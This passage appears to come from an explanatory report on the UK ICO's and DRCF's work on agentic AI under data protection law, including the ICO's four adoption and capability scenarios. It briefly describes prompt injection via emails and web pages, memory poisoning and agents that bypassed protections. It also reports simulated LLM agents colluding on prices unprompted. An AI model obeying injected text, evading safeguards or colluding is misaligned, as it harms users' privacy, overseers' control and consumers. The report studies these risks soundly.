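A model with a high rate can still make fewer mistakes in total if it knows more, because it has fewer questions left to guess at. But the rates differ greatly among models that all work by predicting text, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train and configure them. An organisation's choice of model is therefore part of how it complies with the accuracy principle. The ICO says that different contexts may need different levels of accuracy, depending on the risk of harm. A model that often guesses might be acceptable for drafting property adverts but not for assessing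 applicants.

### Sensitive facts that nobody supplied

An agent can also cause harm when its information about a person is accurate. The law bans the processing of special category data by default, as Rijo explains in *Explaining special category data* (2026). This category includes data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. To use such data, an organisation must meet a condition in Article 9 of the UK GDPR as well as having an ordinary lawful basis.

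An organisation that deploys an agent to manage medical records knows from the start that it will handle special category data. The ICO is more concerned about agents whose goals have nothing to do with such data. A lettings company's agent might infer a disability from benefit payments in a bank statement, or a religion from regular donations, and let this affect its assessment. The ICO says organisations should assess whether their agent could infer and use special category data. If it could, they need a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition, and must tell people that this may happen. Alternatively, they could restrict the agent from making or using these inferences.

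This test is hard to meet because a capable model could infer something about a person's health or beliefs from almost any detailed bank statement. Restricting the agent's access to data will often be more realistic. If the company gave it only monthly totals for income and rent, the agent could still assess whether the applicant can afford the flat, but would have much less from which to infer anything else.

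Many businesses would rely on explicit consent to use sensitive data, because the other conditions mostly cover particular situations such as healthcare, legal claims or a substantial public interest. Consent requires a genuine choice, which an applicant does not have if refusing means losing the flat. The ICO suggests that consent could work where people can use the service properly without giving sensitive data, or can choose to give it for more personalisation.

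When an organisation relies on consent, people have to understand what they are agreeing to, and the organisation can hardly describe an inference that its agent has not made yet. People can also withdraw consent later, and the organisation may then have to find and remove data that has passed through a complicated system. This is hardest if a developer has trained a model on the data. The ICO accepts that removing people's details from a trained model is still an open problem, as Heaton notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026).

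### Security and personal assistants

Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and agents are open to new kinds of attack because they read outside material and act on it. Heaton advises businesses to ask whether an email or web page could cause their agent to send information somewhere it should not go. The ICO also lists attacks that distort an agent's goals, manipulate its reasoning or poison the data in its memory. As with the false court debt, one wrong entry in memory could influence many later decisions, but in this case someone would have put it there on purpose.

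Least privilege helps with security too, since an attacker who takes over an agent can steal only the data the agent can reach. The call for evidence also includes a question about session isolation, which keeps each user's data separate. Without it, an agent that serves many customers could reveal data from one customer's conversation in another's.

These measures protect a single organisation's system, but agents from several organisations may work together. The ICO warns that this could lead to a "compound loss of privacy", because the organisations may differ in their security, transparency and technical standards. It says the problem may persist even if the organisations have taken the best steps to build in data protection.

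Personal assistants are the hardest case for data minimisation. A general-purpose assistant might need data on its user's preferences and past behaviour, and access to her messages, calendar, accounts, household devices and possibly her ID. It may also handle information about the people she deals with. The assistant brings together data that separate services used to hold, so a single breach could expose all of it.

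The ICO warns that this access could undermine existing protections, including encryption. End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading its users' messages, but it does not protect those messages if an assistant opens them and sends copies to its provider. The ICO expects that most people will not build their own assistants, so they will have to trust another company with this access. Personal information might also become embedded in a personalised model, and outsiders might be able to extract it if the provider shares the model more widely.

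The ICO says some of these risks come from business models and product design rather than the technology itself. A provider could instead keep the assistant's memory on the user's own device, or ask for access to each service only when a task requires it. A provider that makes money from what it knows about its users has less reason to do either.

### Inferences in online advertising

Advertising is one way to make money from that knowledge. Agentic AI creates no new data protection requirements for advertising, but the ICO says in *AdTech 3.0* that advertising systems may combine what people type in conversations with their behaviour and other signals. The systems could then infer things that people never disclosed and would not reasonably expect them to work out. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about constant thirst and low-sugar recipes, then start seeing adverts for diabetes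 products.

The existing rules cover this. The user asked for recipes, so using her questions to target adverts is a different purpose, and an inference that she has diabetes would be special category data. Advertising already involves sensitive inferences. Rijo points out that they can come from ordinary signals in bid requests, the messages that offer advertising space to buyers. Conversations reveal more, because people often explain their problems to a chatbot in detail.

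The ICO says organisations need to understand what information enters their systems and which inferences influence adverts. People need to be able to recognise advertising in unfamiliar forms and understand how their prompts and earlier interactions affect what they see. The rules on cookies and similar technologies in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 still apply. The ICO thinks greater automation should help organisations pass people's choices along the supply chain, including when someone withdraws consent.

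The ICO also thinks the technology could make advertising less intrusive, since some emerging models involve fewer intermediaries, limit access to personal information or use less detailed signals. For instance, a chatbot could choose an advert using only the current question, without keeping a profile of the user. The ICO says these benefits depend on how organisations design the technology and the wider advertising model.

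## The four scenarios and the ICO's proposals to developers

How much trouble agents cause under data protection law will depend on how capable they become and how many people use them. The ICO could not predict either, so it wrote four scenarios. It also described six kinds of tool it would like developers to build.

### How the ICO made the scenarios

The ICO's *Annex I* explains the method. Staff began with desk research, then interviewed academics, interest groups and companies about likely uses of agents, the best and worst outcomes, and ways to keep agents under control.

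The ICO also ran two internal workshops using an adapted version of Futurecast, a role-playing exercise from the United Nations' innovation lab, Global Pulse. Participants played people and organisations that could shape agentic AI or be affected by it. They worked through a timeline of imagined events and considered political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors. The second workshop had different participants so that the ICO could see which themes came up again, and these were control, transparency and economic effects.

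Staff then listed more than two dozen variables that might shape the future of agentic AI. They ranked these by impact, uncertainty and relevance to information rights, and narrowed the list to adoption, capability and market diversity. They drafted four scenarios for each possible pair, showed the drafts to colleagues and used them to frame questions for outside experts. In the end they kept the pair of adoption and capability.

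| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | 1. Scarce, simple agents | 2. Just good enough to be everywhere |
| **High capability** | 3. Agents in waiting | 4. Ubiquitous agents |

In the ICO's scenarios, low-capability agents are not much more sophisticated than the chatbots and automated tools of early 2026, and they fail unpredictably. High-capability agents handle harder problems with more autonomy, and some can edit their own code. None of the scenarios includes superintelligence or agents that greatly speed up AI research.

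### What goes wrong in each scenario

In the "scarce, simple agents" scenario, agentic AI has not lived up to its marketing. Most organisations that use agents keep them to low-risk tasks and have people check the results. Harm comes from the few organisations that give agents work they cannot do reliably, and from employees who use agents without permission. Each deployment is fairly isolated, so a failure is unlikely to spread. The ICO expects some complaints about bad experiences and data breaches, but not an excessive number.

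In the scenario "just good enough to be everywhere", companies and public bodies build agents into shopping apps, banking portals and government services even though the agents often make mistakes. The agents send data to the wrong people, collect it without a legal basis and generate false information about people on a large scale. The ICO has to intervene often but becomes very familiar with this kind of complaint. Some of the "agents" are ordinary software with a new label, or low-paid workers standing in for an AI.

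In the "agents in waiting" scenario, agents work well, but high costs, public distrust or unclear liability limit their use. Most users are specialists. Their pilot projects may still involve highly sensitive data, and developers may care more about proving that an agent works than about privacy. The ICO has fewer cases, but they are complex, and each is different because organisations build agents for particular uses.

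In the "ubiquitous agents" scenario, capable agents are common across the economy, and people can get new ones from marketplaces similar to app stores. Much of the harm comes from agents doing what their users asked, such as gathering information about someone from many sources. Inexperienced or malicious users can also have agents build software that breaks data protection law. Agents become part of the ICO's everyday work, and investigations are difficult because mistakes are hard to spot among so much activity.

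Low-capability agents cause harm mostly through errors and poor deployment, while high-capability agents cause it mostly through misuse or by working as intended. If a man asks an agent to find his former partner's new address, a weak agent might give him a stranger's address, which is an accuracy problem, while a strong agent would find the right one and put her in danger. The household exemption may mean that data protection law does not apply to the man, although the criminal law on harassment still could. The company that provides the agent would still have duties as a controller.

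The law firm Lewis Silkin writes that the ICO considers "just good enough to be everywhere" and "ubiquitous agents" likely to matter most to organisations, because both involve high adoption. The ICO does not rank the scenarios in the chapter that describes them, so this is better treated as the firm's own reading. It makes sense for a typical business, but a hospital testing an agent on patient records might learn more from "agents in waiting".

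### Weaknesses of the grid

The ICO uses "capability" to cover autonomy, reliability, alignment, the range of tasks an agent can do and several other traits. It acknowledges that these may not improve together. For example, agents could become much faster but not much more reliable. It considers treating capability as a single variable good enough for its purposes.

The four scenarios leave out an important case, a highly capable agent that its operator cannot reliably control. In both high-capability scenarios, the ICO assumes that developers have made some advances in controlling agents. Without that control, an agent could make the same errors as a weak one but with much greater access and reach. In October, the ICO asked developers about incidents in which agents bypassed protections, and these are closer to the missing case than to any of the four scenarios.

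Combining these traits also affects the contrast between errors and misuse. If high capability includes reliability by definition, errors will necessarily be rarer in the high-capability scenarios. The contrast is useful for planning, but it is not evidence that more powerful agents will make fewer harmful mistakes.

The ICO says in *Annex I* that variables should be independent, and it drafted several sets of scenarios partly to avoid pairs that were too closely correlated. Capability and adoption probably still affect each other, because businesses are more likely to buy agents that work, and their spending helps pay for better ones. The ICO describes similar links in its own scenarios. When weak agents are everywhere, their providers use the data to train more sophisticated models. When agents are weak and scarce, investment falls, which raises prices and discourages use. "Just good enough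 to be everywhere" and "agents in waiting" may therefore be temporary stages, but they are still worth planning for because either could last for years.

The ICO gives no probabilities for the scenarios because it wanted to prepare for several futures without predicting one. That is reasonable for a regulator planning its own work, but it does not help a company decide how much to spend on preparing for each. The ICO says scenario planning should produce indicators of which future is approaching. It plans to follow adoption rates but does not say what share of businesses must use agents for adoption to count as high.

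### The joint paper by four regulators

The ICO and its three partners in the DRCF used the same grid for their joint foresight paper of 31 March 2026, *The Future of Agentic AI*. Specialists from the four regulators met to discuss each scenario and looked for places where their powers overlapped or seemed to conflict. The paper also draws on responses to a public call for views from autumn 2025. Like the ICO's report, it is not a statement of policy.

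The regulators agree that existing UK law covers agents. A single retail assistant could concern all four of them, because it could raise questions about data protection, financial regulation, online safety and competition. Their aims may sometimes conflict. Some respondents said that people must be able to move their data from one assistant to another, because otherwise the few companies that already hold the data may dominate the market. This would help competition, but it could leave copies of very detailed personal data with more companies.

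The paper covers harms to markets that the ICO's report mostly does not address. In simulated markets, researchers found that LLM-based agents repeatedly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The DRCF cautions that these results come from controlled experiments, not real markets.

The DRCF also describes five levels of autonomy:

1. A tool does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document.
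2. An assistant plans a few steps and suggests what to do next, but leaves the user to carry it out.
3. An operator completes a limited workflow once someone authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim.
4. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions.
5. An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

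In March, the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels largely theoretical. These levels are more useful than the ICO's broad "capability" for judging a particular agent, because they mostly describe how much the agent may do alone. A company can ask separately whether the agent is reliable enough for that level. The DRCF also lists real-world reliability among the main influences on adoption, which is another reason to doubt that the ICO's two variables are independent.

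The FCA, one of the four regulators, has since gone further. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* of 24 November 2026 contains expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services.

### Which scenario December 2026 resembles

In January, the ICO had seen few large-scale deployments of agents and described low capability as close to the status quo. The UK was therefore starting from something like the "scarce, simple agents" scenario.

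Progress in LLMs did not slow in 2026, although some of the ICO's interviewees had thought it might. The DRCF had already reported a large improvement on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that are conceptually simple for people but hard for AI assistants. In the original study, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. By March, several leading agents scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The DRCF warns that developers can raise scores by repeatedly practising on a benchmark, but agents have also improved at real work. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At least in software development, the DRCF's view that "collaborators" are mostly theoretical is out of date.

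Adoption is harder to judge, and the clearest figures on agents come from finance. In October, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the *Financial Times*, 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The survey data were self-reported by about 100 regulated firms. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the industry body techUK, also describes live deployments in fraud prevention, customer operations, insurance and payments.

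Most of the economy is well behind finance. The ONS, the UK's official statistics office, found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Only a tenth of those users, or roughly 3.5% of all businesses of that size, said they used it extensively. The ONS does not count agents separately, but 18% of these businesses used LLMs, which is probably a rough upper limit on the share that knowingly used agents of the kind the ICO describes.

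In a survey of 1,000 UK consumers by the consultancy EY (*UK embraces AI at scale*, 2026), 74% had recently used AI but only 14% were comfortable with it being fully autonomous.

The evidence best fits the "agents in waiting" scenario, since the technology has improved faster than most organisations have adopted it. It fits only loosely, because the evidence on adoption outside finance is indirect and the October incidents cast doubt on whether developers can control agents as well as the ICO assumes in that scenario. In finance, by contrast, agents are already common, but firms restrict them closely, much as the ICO expects careful organisations to do in "just good enough to be everywhere".

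The ICO's warnings about unauthorised use also look plausible. The ONS found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show how many employees use AI without permission.

The ICO dropped market diversity as a variable, but it may matter as much as the two it kept. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that financial firms reported, according to 凤凰网. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. One supplier's mistake could affect many firms at once, whether their agents were simple or advanced.

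### The tools the ICO wants developers to build

The ICO sees its proposals as part of moving towards the high-capability scenarios. In *Innovation opportunities*, it invites developers to use the Regulatory Sandbox and a free advice service for data protection problems that are holding up new products.

The ICO's first proposal is for agents that comply with data protection law when they make plans. An agent that was set up lawfully can still produce an unlawful plan. For example, an agent told to find new customers might propose copying people's contact details from social media. The ICO is interested in ways to build legal obligations into agents at a fundamental level. This is difficult because many of the obligations require judgement. It is easy to make an agent delete files after six months, but much harder to make one that can tell whether a new use of data is fair.

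The ICO also wants better controls and suggests building them in layers, because no single company or user can prevent every problem. Suppliers would provide basic protections, organisations would decide which information an agent could access, and users would choose what to share with it. The DRCF says common systems for deploying agents already include data controls and points where a human must approve an action. It also cites CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that tracks where data came from and checks an agent's actions against a security policy.

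One obstacle to these controls is "consent fatigue", the DRCF's term for people receiving so many permission requests that they start agreeing automatically. Another is that monitoring an agent may itself require personal data, and the ICO wants research into how much. The same problem would affect the "transparency agents" that the DRCF thinks could one day keep an audit trail of dealings between agentic systems.

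A different kind of agent could protect its user's privacy. In a survey for the ICO, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings. An agent could read these and compare them with the user's preferences. Consent-O-Matic, a browser extension from Aarhus University, already fills in many cookie pop-ups using choices the user makes once, but it follows fixed rules and does not interpret policies. An agent that interpreted policies could misread them, and it would need to learn a lot about its user. It is also unclear when an agent's click would count as the user's consent, which the law requires to be specific and informed.

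Local agents could reduce the amount of data people hand over. Someone looking for a new phone contract normally gives personal details to several companies. The ICO suggests that an agent on the person's own device could compare the offers and choose one without giving the companies any personal information. This would work less well for a loan, because the lender needs to know that the applicant's income is real. The ICO says such agents would have to be combined with privacy-enhancing technologies, some of which let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Phones and laptops cannot run the largest models. When an agent has to use a remote model, encryption can partly protect the data, and the DRCF cites OpenPCC, a standard for encrypting data that people send to AI tools.

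Public bodies could use agents to answer freedom of information requests, which take a lot of time. An agent could sort incoming requests, search the records and track deadlines. Organisations could use similar agents when people ask to see, correct or delete their personal data. The High Court in England approved the use of software to find relevant documents in litigation in 2016. But an agent that also writes the reply might hallucinate a record or include someone else's data. The ICO says organisations would need processes to stop people from receiving false information. The agent would also need access to a large share of the organisation's files, which makes its security especially important.

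Finally, the ICO wants benchmarks for compliance with data protection law. A business can already compare how well agents solve maths problems or complete complex tasks, but it can learn little from those scores about how they handle personal data. The ICO would like tests of both the system, including its set-up and training data, and the actions it takes or recommends. AgentDAM, which Meta researchers released in 2025, covers a small part of this by testing whether web agents avoid using private information that a task does not require.

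A full test of legal compliance would be much harder to design, because the right answer depends on context. An agent might lawfully send a patient's records to a specialist after a GP's referral, but break the law by sending them to the same specialist without a good reason. Developers could also train their agents to do well on a public benchmark. A high score would be useful evidence for a business choosing an agent, but the business would still have to assess the risks of its own use.
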